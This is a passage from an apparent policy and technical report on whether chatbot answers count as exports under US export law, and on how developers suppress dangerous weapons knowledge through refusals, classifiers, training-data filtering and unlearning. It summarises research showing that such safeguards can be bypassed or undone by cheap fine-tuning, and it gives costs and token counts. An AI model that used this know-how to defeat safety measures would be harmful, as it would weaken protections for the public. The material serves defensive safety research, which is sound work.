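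The testers asked straightforward questions and didn't try to get around the models' safeguards, so a determined user could probably have learned more. But the result is weak evidence of how much the answers would help a weapons programme. Nobody built anything from them, so some may have been wrong despite being detailed and plausible. Errors could also matter legally, because the ITAR cover information required to make or use a weapon, which arguably excludes wrong measurements.

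The institute kept the categories secret to avoid giving people a guide. Its article doesn't give the number of answers or explain how the expert ruled out information that was already public, so an outsider can't tell how many of the answers the public-domain exclusion would cover.

### Who exports an answer

Under the EAR, the exporter is roughly the person in the United States with the authority to decide on and control sending an item abroad. The ITAR don't define "exporter" but seem to assume something similar. A foreign user who asks a chatbot a question can't be the exporter, because he is receiving the information. The institute concludes that the exporter is the company that developed the model, hosts it and gave him access.

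That seems right for a company serving its own model, since hardly anyone else could be responsible. Responsibility is less clear when another business builds a product on the model, as Legion did with Fable 5. The institute leaves aside open-weight models, which would be harder still because the developer doesn't send the answer when a user runs the model on his own computer.

In June, Commerce had trouble explaining why remote use of a model was an export, because the customer never receives the weights. A single answer does not raise this problem because the user does receive it, as the Harvard Law Review essay accepts. But officials would still have to identify the answer and the controlled item it helps to produce, and the June letter identified neither. This would be easier when penalising a company for a past answer than when banning a model for answers it has not yet given.

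Roth could argue to a jury about what he had known, but civil penalties don't depend on knowledge. An AI company could be liable for them even if it showed that it had no idea what its model would write, or that the user had tricked the model.

If a company's model gave a billion answers a day and one in ten million sent controlled data to a foreign user without a licence, the company would commit 100 violations a day. Officials would probably not pursue most of them, but a company in a dispute with the government, as Anthropic was in June, might not want to rely on that.

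Companies can manage the same risk more easily among their own employees, whose nationality they can check, than among anonymous users. A foreign engineer may use an unreleased model that is more capable than the public version and has fewer safeguards, and its answers to her could be deemed exports. The institute recommends the technology control plans that universities and defence contractors already use, which include staff screening, training, audits and records of who used what.

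### When a model combines public facts

A company would naturally argue that its model's answers are public because the model learned from public text. This defence works well under the EAR if the model repeats something from an open website. The institute replies that models can also produce unpublished information by combining scattered facts or reasoning beyond them.

Older official guidance offers some support to both sides. BIS's *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, a set of questions and answers about the EAR, says that information available in public libraries stays uncontrolled even when customers pay an expensive service to retrieve and organise it. But the same guidance says a professor may well need a licence to advise a foreign company on making microscopic devices, because applying her expertise abroad counts as exporting it.

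A chatbot can act as either the library service or the consultant. In the earlier example of a rattling driver's seat in a controlled vehicle, a chatbot that summarises three published papers on seat vibration at a foreign user's request is acting like the library service. If the user instead uploads his own measurements and the chatbot calculates how thick the padding should be, it is acting like the consultant, and the public-text defence is weak.

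A model could also read three papers that disagree and tell a user which measurement to trust. Its answer would use only public figures but add a judgement that isn't public. Judge Warren credited Morland with much the same skill when he stopped *The Progressive* from publishing Morland's article. The law on such answers is unsettled, and they are probably the most useful help a capable model can give.

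Under the EAR's exclusion for published information, a company might need a licence to show the padding calculation privately to one foreign user, but posting it on an open website would normally free it from control. People worried about dangerous answers would not want companies to avoid the licence requirement this way, because publishing the answers makes them available to everyone.

Publishing Restricted Data wouldn't remove the controls on it in the same way. But privately generated nuclear information needs a written decision before it counts as Restricted Data, and nobody could have made that decision about an answer a model has just written.

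A company facing penalties could also raise a free-speech defence. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, think the First Amendment may give models' outputs some protection. But the Ninth Circuit rejected Chi Mak's challenge to the arms-export law, which suggests that this defence would be hard to make for technical data, at least when the information is not already public.

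### The developers' dilemma

The institute argues that developers have no good way to comply. They can't reliably check each answer as the model writes it, because an expert may need hours to classify technical information, and the result also depends on users' nationality and location, which they can misstate. Blocking every controlled subject would make models useless for much ordinary engineering and research, while ignoring the rules risks penalties.

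A company can reduce this problem by blocking the most dangerous subjects and accepting some legal risk on the rest. The institute recommends that the government adopt roughly this approach, with strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and more flexibility elsewhere, and it accepts that filters will sometimes fail. But a company that does this today has no assurance that officials will agree.

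Another objection is that foreigners can ask a foreign model instead. According to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the day after the June order and advertised its borderless access. The EAR let officials loosen a control when comparable items are available abroad, but officials have to assess each item separately. That process suits machine tools better than a model that can answer questions on thousands of subjects.

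That release shows that foreigners have an alternative, but not that the alternative answers a particular weapons question equally well. In June, Anthropic made this kind of comparison for the software flaws. The institute tested only American models, so its results can't show whether a refusal by an American model would keep any information from a foreign user.

As of early December 2026, neither the State Department nor the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) appears to have published guidance on when a model's answer counts as an export. BIS (2026) described its November rule as concerning remote access to chips and servers. Just Security warned in June that unless the government considered broader AI safety rules, Commerce might have no option but to issue more private, one-off orders like Anthropic's.

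### How export rules can hinder safety testing

Before releasing a powerful model, the large AI companies test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Many of the experts who run these tests are foreign. If an American tester shows a British colleague a dangerous answer, even in an office in San Francisco, that can be a "deemed export" to Britain. Getting permission to share it can take a month or more, while companies often want to finish testing within weeks.

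Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that export controls encourage companies to exclude foreign experts or test less thoroughly. Khawam and Schnabel work at the Law Reform Institute, which argues that models' answers can be exports. The two positions are compatible, but the law they describe is awkward, because a company may need to test for controlled information without being free to show the testers what it finds.

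The EAR are probably the smaller obstacle. They allow exports of some biological technology without a licence to members of the Australia Group, 43 countries that cooperate against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. That covers many of the British, Canadian and European experts companies want to use. The ITAR are stricter on information about biological agents designed or modified for military use. Their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude biological agents. The agencies that administer these rules can both authorise repeated disclosures to named people over several years, which helps a company with a permanent team but not one that suddenly needs a new specialist.

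American testers have a separate worry, because the EAR forbid Americans anywhere in the world to provide a service they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think good-faith testing shouldn't count as such a service, which seems plainly right. They want BIS to confirm this because a researcher could otherwise fear prison for asking a model a dangerous question.

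They don't identify any test that a company delayed or abandoned. But OpenAI told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks" to safety testing, and asked for general permission to test for biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological risks. The company had an interest in lighter rules, and the June order is better evidence because it cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while the institute was testing Anthropic's models.

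Bloomfield and colleagues propose exemptions for approved organisations, possibly limited to testers from low-risk countries, with staff screening and records that officials could inspect. They would keep developers liable for what their models tell the public, because liability gives companies a reason to look for dangerous answers before release. That incentive works properly only if companies can legally search for those answers.

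### Refusals and output classifiers

Companies mostly deal with dangerous questions by restricting what the model discloses. They train the model to refuse, or they run a classifier that can block an answer or flag it for review. Neither method removes the knowledge from the model. A secrecy order has the same limit, since an inventor who is forbidden to describe her invention still knows how it works.

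A company that leaves the knowledge in a model can decide who may use it. Anthropic's safeguards plan describes classifiers that block worrying uses as they happen and more powerful ones that look afterwards for attempts to defeat the safeguards. Anthropic gives some users models whose answers these classifiers don't restrict. A company can also correct a classifier without retraining the main model, as Anthropic did after Amazon's researchers reported their technique in June.

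The disadvantage is that the safeguard has to work every time a user asks. Just Security cites research in which professional testers got past models' defences more than 70% of the time. That figure may not hold for every current model, but it makes a legal duty to prevent every answer containing controlled information look unrealistic.

A company also has to know which answers to block. The Munitions List is public, but it describes kinds of equipment, not the sentences a model might write about them. For nuclear weapons, many of the important details are secret. Officials can't correct a model's description of a bomb without revealing some of those details, and a full list of forbidden facts would itself be a guide to building the weapon.

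### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, found a partial solution by testing a model in a top-secret environment, where officials could examine its answers without revealing classified information to the company. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA staff began testing Claude 3 Sonnet for dangerous nuclear knowledge in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first time such an advanced model had been used in a top-secret environment.

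After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Officials wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which it announced in August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

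The list presumably describes what a worrying conversation looks like without stating the secrets themselves. A classifier built this way can work without checking whether the model's answer is correct. This is also safer, because if a classifier blocked only correct answers, blocking an answer would confirm it. But a classifier that judges conversations by their subject and apparent purpose will flag some harmless ones.

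The NNSA couldn't share classified material, and Anthropic didn't want to hand over its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic generated these prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*) from examples the NNSA supplied. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, and NNSA staff checked the results. They then refined the classifier together and repeated the process.

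| Measure in the preliminary test | Result |
|---|---|
| Worrying prompts that the classifier caught | 94.8% |
| Harmless prompts that it wrongly flagged | None |
| All prompts that it labelled correctly | 96.2% |

These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were worrying (3.8 / 5.2), because the classifier's only errors were missing 5.2% of the worrying prompts, and those misses made up 3.8% of the whole set. If the set had about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless prompts would still have about a one-in-five chance of making no errors on 80 of them.

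In real use, almost all nuclear conversations are harmless, so even a small false-alarm rate matters. Suppose people had 10,000 harmless conversations and 10 dangerous ones. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the classifier would flag about 200 harmless conversations along with nine or ten dangerous ones, and somebody would have to tell them apart.

The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic began using it on a percentage of Claude's conversations. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged some conversations in which users were only discussing events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless.

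The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's testing team who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but it wasn't a hard test because their prompts were deliberately worrying. Anthropic didn't publish a detection rate for real conversations. Measuring one would be difficult because dangerous conversations that the classifier misses look the same in Anthropic's records as harmless ones.

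## Filtering dangerous material out of training data

Filtering, unlike refusals and classifiers, reduces what a model can reveal if a safeguard fails or someone downloads and alters its weights.

The developer has to decide which of hundreds of millions of documents to remove, too many for people to read. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, describes how to do this in unusual detail. They could describe their method openly because they filtered out biology that experts had chosen as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge.

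### A filter with two stages

The team's main collection held about 410 million web documents, or 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A final phase of training added 50 billion tokens with a higher share of scientific and instructional text.

The filter began with a word list. Other researchers had gathered papers on sensitive biology for a test called WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model pick technical terms out of about 15,000 of these papers and check that each term was relevant to the sensitive subject. They dropped terms that appeared mostly in general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. A simple program searched every document for these terms and passed any document that contained fewer than two. About 92% of the main collection passed.

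The team could then review the rest with a classifier, a small language model it had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. A word search can't tell a hospital leaflet from a virology paper if they share several technical terms, but a classifier can use the surrounding text. The team erred heavily towards removal, cutting any document that the classifier gave more than about a 1% probability of being sensitive.

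The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list caught, which was 8.4% of the main collection and 9.4% of the documents in the final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 5.0% of the documents there. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and all trained on the same amount of text. Even filtering all the data with both the word list and the classifier added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

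The team published its models and code but withheld the removed documents as a precaution. A good filter creates its own compilation problem because it gathers scattered dangerous documents in one place. A company filtering for real weapons knowledge would have to guard that collection or delete it. It might also want to keep its word list secret, much as the patent office classifies its list of sensitive inventions.

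### What the filtered models still knew

WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test with four answers to each question, so guessing should give a score of 25%. But a model that always picked the longest answer would score 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

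| Test | No filter | Word list only | Word list, with classifier in final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive biology, all choices shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Sensitive biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the harder version, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. When they were shown all the answer choices, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, though some of that may have come from skill at multiple-choice tests. Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability.

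However, these models were weak. To save money, the team trained them only until the unfiltered one answered just over half of the original WMDP-Bio questions correctly. And the test measures factual knowledge, not whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

### Training the knowledge back in

The team then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on the sensitive papers. In the longest attack, they trained on 24,453 papers twice, which took 305 million tokens and about 10,000 small updates to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid those safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge.

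Ten thousand steps is a short training run. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such a run costs about $50 and interprets the result as the amount of training needed to recover what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is cheap but suggest that the main obstacle is getting good text. The WMDP papers and test questions cost more than $200,000 to assemble, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

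A lone attacker would have to redo the gathering and expert selection that the filter had undone. But as with the printed ciphers, only one person has to do the work, because others can download the resulting model.

### Supplying the facts in the prompt

A filtered model can also use a removed fact without further training if the text supplied with a question contains it. Suppose a developer removed every document about bicycle repair. The model would not know that the left pedal unscrews clockwise, but if a user pasted in the relevant page of a repair manual, it could still say which way to turn the spanner, because it learned to read instructions from other documents.

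O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that another model wrote from the summaries of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert alone but trivial with the summary at hand. The filtered models did well when the summary was in the prompt. A safeguard the team added after training made models much worse at using such passages, but nothing they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

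The team argues that if a search tool can find the passage, the user could have found it without the model. This is persuasive when one paper contains the answer, but less so when the facts are scattered over thirty papers that disagree, because the user then mainly needs help choosing among them.

### Removing words instead of documents

A newspaper article on indoor farming might have one sentence about salmonella. A filter that works on whole documents has to either keep that sentence or remove the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They had good reason to think that fragments matter, because GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in a few of its English training documents.

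Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from models while preserving related knowledge, such as biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and both token and document filtering became more effective as the models grew. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the training compute to match the token-filtered model on medical text, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost only a little of its biology knowledge.

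The 7,000-fold figure measures how poorly the model learned medicine during its original training, not how hard the model is to teach afterwards. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers, the token-filtered model needed about 13 times as much text to catch up as a model treated with a leading unlearning method, while the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much.

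### Protein models

Some biological models learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They are small, and developers usually release their weights. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues reported the effects of removing viral proteins from the training data of such models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

The filter made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size, as in Rathi and Radford's study. For the harder task of predicting what a mutation does, the filter had a clear effect only in the two largest models. Most of the decline was in one family, the retroviruses, on which the unfiltered models had performed best.

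Fine-tuning on the missing proteins almost entirely restored the lost ability. Larger models took more computing, but even the largest needed only $47 to $79 worth. Those figures exclude the cost of finding the data, an omission the researchers consider reasonable because most of the relevant protein sequences are already public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard for these models.

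### Training against the removed material

In *DETER*, a November 2026 study, Glarou and Jaggi tested whether documents filtered out of the training data could still be useful in training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on some of these documents that made the correct next token less likely instead of more likely. They expected this to keep the model from learning the subject indirectly from the remaining text.

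They tested on ordinary medical text, so the results are not direct evidence about weapons. They measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, while one with the reverse steps needed 2.09 million, or 20 times as many. At 113 million parameters, the advantage was only threefold. General performance fell only slightly.

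The reverse steps raised the requirement about twentyfold, but it was still small. At the average length of the papers in O'Brien and colleagues' attack, it rose from about 16 papers to about 335. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that every model they tested caught up with the unfiltered one.

| Study | Material removed | Largest model | Further training to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Sensitive biology papers | 6.9 billion parameters | Resisted up to 305 million tokens |
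| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | $47 to $79 of computing |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | Medical text | 1 billion | 0.10 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with reverse steps | Medical text | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens |

Filtering resisted 305 million tokens of fine-tuning in one study and failed after 0.10 million in another. The studies differ in model size and training, but the main reason is probably that they used different tests. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the next token of a medical paper, which can improve quickly once the model picks up the vocabulary and style. A claim that a model resists a given number of tokens of fine-tuning therefore means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

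### How filtering errors add up

Suppose a developer has 400 million documents, of which 100,000 are dangerous. The table compares a broad word list, a narrow one, and a broad list followed by a classifier. The classifier in this example removes 95% of the dangerous documents it receives and 10% of the harmless ones.

| Filter | Dangerous documents missed | Harmless documents flagged | Dangerous documents left | Harmless documents lost |
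|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad word list | 2% | 8% | 2,000 | 32 million |
| Narrow word list | 20% | 1% | 20,000 | 4 million |
| Broad list, then classifier | 6.9% | 0.8% | 6,900 | 3.2 million |

The broad list misses 2% of the dangerous documents, but only about one in 330 of the documents it removes is dangerous. Adding the classifier keeps nearly 29 million more harmless documents but lets through another 4,900 dangerous ones. The combination still removes fewer harmless documents and misses fewer dangerous ones than the narrow list. The 2% miss rate is close to what O'Brien and colleagues measured for their own word list, while the other figures are illustrative.

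Filtering is weakest against facts that are already widely copied. A filter that misses 2% of dangerous pages has a 2% chance of letting through a fact that appears on only one page. If the fact appears on 50 pages and the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one page gets through is 64% (1 − 0.98^50). The problem is worse if the model can learn from very few examples.

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of errors by randomly changing some of their classifier's labels. Even a small increase in mistakes made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by removing more text, but this also reduced the models' general ability.

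A filter's error rate is also hard to know in advance. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared several classifiers at Anthropic using artificial examples. The one that scored best took too much compute to run on everything, so they tried it as a second check on documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. The resulting model knew slightly more about weapons than one trained without any filter. They suspect this happened because real web pages were too different from the artificial examples. Language is another problem. O'Brien and colleagues filtered an English collection, and a list of English terms would miss much of the same material in Russian or Chinese.

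### What the large developers do

According to Rathi and Radford, most leading developers do some safety filtering but publish little about it. When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it said it had filtered the training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that companies are "incredibly secretive" and avoid giving details for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks.

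Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite a study that found the filtering of gpt-oss's training data ineffective. They suspect that the details of a filter matter a great deal. But companies' reports often omit how much data they removed or how much computing they used to filter it, which makes failures hard to learn from.

In one experiment published by Anthropic, Chen and colleagues filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data, which lowered a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would give 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. The researchers found no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities. The drop in dangerous knowledge was much smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues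 achieved, but the two studies used different models, filters and tests.

A company may also want some customers, such as a vaccine laboratory, to have the knowledge it filters out for the public. It would then have to train two separate models, which is very expensive. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an alternative called GRAM, developed with the research company AE Studio. GRAM adds a separate group of weights for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, only the virology group changes, and the developer can later delete that group or keep it for trusted users.

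In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering, including at resisting fine-tuning. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. But it would suit a release like that of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the public version would lack some of the knowledge instead of only having stronger safeguards.

Neither method works well if the dangerous knowledge is inseparable from useful knowledge, as it may be with finding software flaws.

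### Models that can search or work things out

Filtering offers less protection once a model can look things up. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, mentions online search as a limit on what training alone can guarantee. A company that hosts its model can restrict the search tool or monitor its results. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could even benefit from the model's ability to look things up, by training one filtered model and giving only trusted users access to a library of sensitive documents. Users of an open-weight model, however, can connect any search tool they like.

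A capable model might also work out the missing facts. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from filtered training data. The physicists in the Livermore experiment did something similar with published science, and a filter that removed every description of a bomb would still leave physics textbooks in the training data.

How long filtering stays effective probably depends on the subject. A model can find a flaw in a program by reading the code, and it can check a calculation without a physical experiment. But a virus's genetic sequence does not reliably show how the virus will behave in an animal, so someone usually has to run the experiment. If the only record of the result is missing from the training data, the model may not be able to work it out by reasoning. This suggests that filtering will stay effective longer for experimental results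 than for anything a model can derive.

The published experiments can't settle the question because they all used models far smaller than today's best. In the studies that compared sizes, filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from a few examples that slip through the filter or that a user supplies. They take some consolation that a model without the knowledge would have to reason at length about the dangerous subject, which would give a monitor more to notice. That helps only when a company hosts and monitors the model.

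### When other developers do not filter

A person who wants dangerous help can choose a model whose developer did not filter its training data. The benefit of filtering therefore depends on how much better the developer's model would have been at the dangerous task, without the filter, than the best unfiltered alternative. If people can download an equally capable unfiltered model, filtering does almost nothing to stop a determined user, though it still keeps the developer's own model from giving the information to someone who asks casually.

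Filtering may be worthwhile for the most capable models. If open-weight models lag behind them by six to twelve months, as Casper and colleagues estimate, a company that filters its most capable model could keep a new level of dangerous help from becoming available for about that long, provided that the dangerous ability depends on the removed text. After that, the benefit depends on what open-weight developers have done.

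Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes that third parties can also restore the missing material by fine-tuning a filtered model on it, if it remains on the web. Developers are also guessing at what to leave out. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Axios that there is no expert-backed guidance on which viral data pose a meaningful risk.

### Graded access to new biological data

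Some biologists would therefore restrict the most sensitive data before any developer can collect them. More than 100 researchers have called for such safeguards, as Iraola Iribarren (2026) reported for Euronews. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose sorting biological data into five levels. The vast majority would fall in the lowest level and stay open.

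| Level | Kind of data | Condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below | None |
| 1 | Basic data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics infect and move between species | Verified identity |
| 3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment | Approval of the particular use |
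| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

For the top two levels, scientists would run their own programs on the data inside a secure computing system, and only results that had passed a check could leave. If they trained a model there on the most hazardous material, they could not take its weights away. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, though not for training very large models.

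The rules would cover only newly created data, so officials would not have to take back material already released, as the Energy Department tried to do. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Researchers could then appeal to an independent body. An inventor under a secrecy order can appeal only within the government and has none of the other protections.

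The proposal would bind all scientists, including those without government funding. In the United States, a law that required private researchers to get permission before sharing their results would probably face a challenge as a prior restraint. The proposal's deadlines and appeals resemble the safeguards Judge Fletcher listed in *Bernstein*, but they might not be enough. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions on data about any virus causing a significant outbreak, when sharing quickly matters most.

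The protein study offers some support for controls of this kind. Removing one group of viruses had little effect on the models' performance on others, so a developer without the data for a family could not easily make up for it with data on its relatives. But officials would therefore have to protect the data on each dangerous family separately. Bloomfield and colleagues also concede that some models already predict from a virus's sequence alone how well it will thrive, without the experimental data that the upper levels would protect.

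Controls at source would reach developers who have no interest in filtering, including foreign ones, because they can't train on data they can't get. The controls would work only if other countries with major biology laboratories adopted similar rules, since a dataset that one of them posts openly is available to everyone. They also wouldn't cover the older viral sequences, which are already public and were enough to restore Maiwald and colleagues' largest filtered model for less than $80.

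## Removing knowledge from a trained model

Filtering only works before training. If testers found that a finished model contained too much knowledge about dangerous viruses, the developer would have to filter the data and retrain the model from scratch. Unlearning is meant to avoid that expense by removing the knowledge from the finished model, usually with a short round of further training.

A model has no separate record of a fact to delete, so the developer adjusts the weights until the model stops answering questions on the subject. The developer then has to find out whether the knowledge is gone or is still in the weights but no longer appears in the model's answers.

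### Erasure and suppression

Researchers test unlearned models by retraining them on the knowledge they were meant to lose. If a model regains the knowledge much faster than a model that never had it can learn it, the unlearning probably suppressed the knowledge without erasing it. Similarly, you might not be able to tell from one bad piano performance whether the player never learned or played well as a child but hasn't touched a piano for twenty years, but you probably could after a month of lessons.

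In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost identical outputs, even on Korean text. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean, but when the researchers trained both models on Korean, it learned much faster than the English-only one. The same thing happened with multiplication and division. Even a perfect result on a test of a model's outputs therefore can't show that the model has lost the knowledge.

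However, fast relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there. A Spanish speaker can learn Italian quickly without having studied it before. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives mathematical examples in which a model retains no information about the removed data, yet a single training step restores the ability. So even if a developer could achieve erasure, it would not guarantee tamper resistance.

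### Representation misdirection

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), along with the WMDP test, whose biology questions O'Brien and colleagues later used to test filtering. The test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. Most cover knowledge that is close to, or leads up to, something dangerous, so that the test itself doesn't become a guide. Li, Pan and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive and had the rest checked against the ITAR and the EAR, so export law helped shape the standard test of what a model should not know.

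RMU needs two collections of text. The forget set covers the knowledge to remove, and for biology it consists of the research papers on which the test questions are based. The retain set represents everything the model should keep, and Li and colleagues used general text from Wikipedia for it.

As a model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations, which it passes to the next layer. RMU picks one layer and trains the model to make the following total as small as possible:

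total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss is the average squared distance between the model's activations on the forget set and a fixed target, c × u, where u is a random direction and c sets the target's size. The retain loss is the average squared distance between the model's activations on the retain set and the original model's activations on the same text. The developer chooses α, which sets how heavily to penalise changes on harmless text.

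Suppose a layer produced only two numbers for each token and the target was (6, 8). If the original activations on a dangerous token are (1, 2), the forget loss is 5² + 6² = 61. Training might move them to (5, 7), which cuts the loss to 2. If the same training shifts a harmless token from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1), the retain loss is 0.01. Multiplied by α, which Li and colleagues set to 1,200 for one model, this adds 12. The total loss still falls from 61 to 14, so training favours the change, but a much larger shift on harmless text would have cancelled the gain.

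After RMU, the later layers receive large, meaningless activations whenever the text is about a subject targeted for removal, and the model tends to produce gibberish. The table shows the effect on Yi-34B, an open-weight model with 34 billion parameters. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 75.3% | 30.7% |
| WMDP computer security | 49.7% | 29.0% |
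| General knowledge (MMLU, a broad academic exam) | 72.6% | 70.6% |
| College biology | 88.9% | 84.0% |
| Virology | 57.2% | 22.3% |
| College computer science | 63.0% | 57.0% |
| Computer security | 84.0% | 46.0% |

Li and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge by training simple classifiers to read the answers from the model's activations, but these did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for a prompt that would defeat the safeguards succeeded on the original Yi-34B within 50 steps and failed on the unlearned version after 2,500, although they tried this on only two questions.

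However, when Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned 7-billion-parameter model on the computer security forget set, its score recovered. They conceded that RMU, which changes only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis that supports this, attributing much of RMU's effect to noise that the model adds when it detects a harmful subject.

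Researchers still use WMDP as a standard test and RMU as a standard comparison, but newer methods score better than RMU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method that left models of 8 billion and 34 billion parameters with less dangerous knowledge than RMU did, and slightly more general knowledge. These scores are for models that no one has tampered with.

### How quickly the knowledge returns

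O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to make models tamper-resistant and found that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, could consistently undo them. Standard unlearning methods did no better in the 2026 results.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to treat the unwanted text, called the forget set, as a bad answer. NPO cut the score of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, to 26% on the WMDP biology questions. Fine-tuning on 60 samples from the forget set raised it to 63%, close to the 63.7% that Li and colleagues had measured before any unlearning. A hardened version called BECON held the score to 36% after the same attack. That is a clear improvement, but 60 samples is a very mild attack compared with the more than 24,000 papers that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered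 models.

Glarou and Jaggi also put RMU through their fine-tuning test on medical papers, after applying it to models that they had already filtered.

| Method | Model size | Further training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 7 billion parameters | 60 samples | 63% on WMDP biology |
| NPO with BECON | 7 billion | 60 samples | 36% on WMDP biology |
| Filtering, then RMU | 113 million | 0.17 million tokens | Matched the unfiltered model |
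| Filtering alone | 1 billion | 0.10 million tokens | Matched the unfiltered model |
| Filtering, then RMU | 1 billion | 0.15 million tokens | Matched the unfiltered model |

At the larger size, adding RMU raised the number of medical papers required from about 16 to about 24. A bigger model didn't help either, since the 1-billion-parameter model needed slightly less text than the smallest one.

Before fine-tuning, the largest RMU model did worst on medical questions. The model trained with Glarou and Jaggi's reverse steps did better, but it needed nearly 14 times as much text to recover. A developer who compared only the models' answers before fine-tuning would have chosen the much weaker safeguard.

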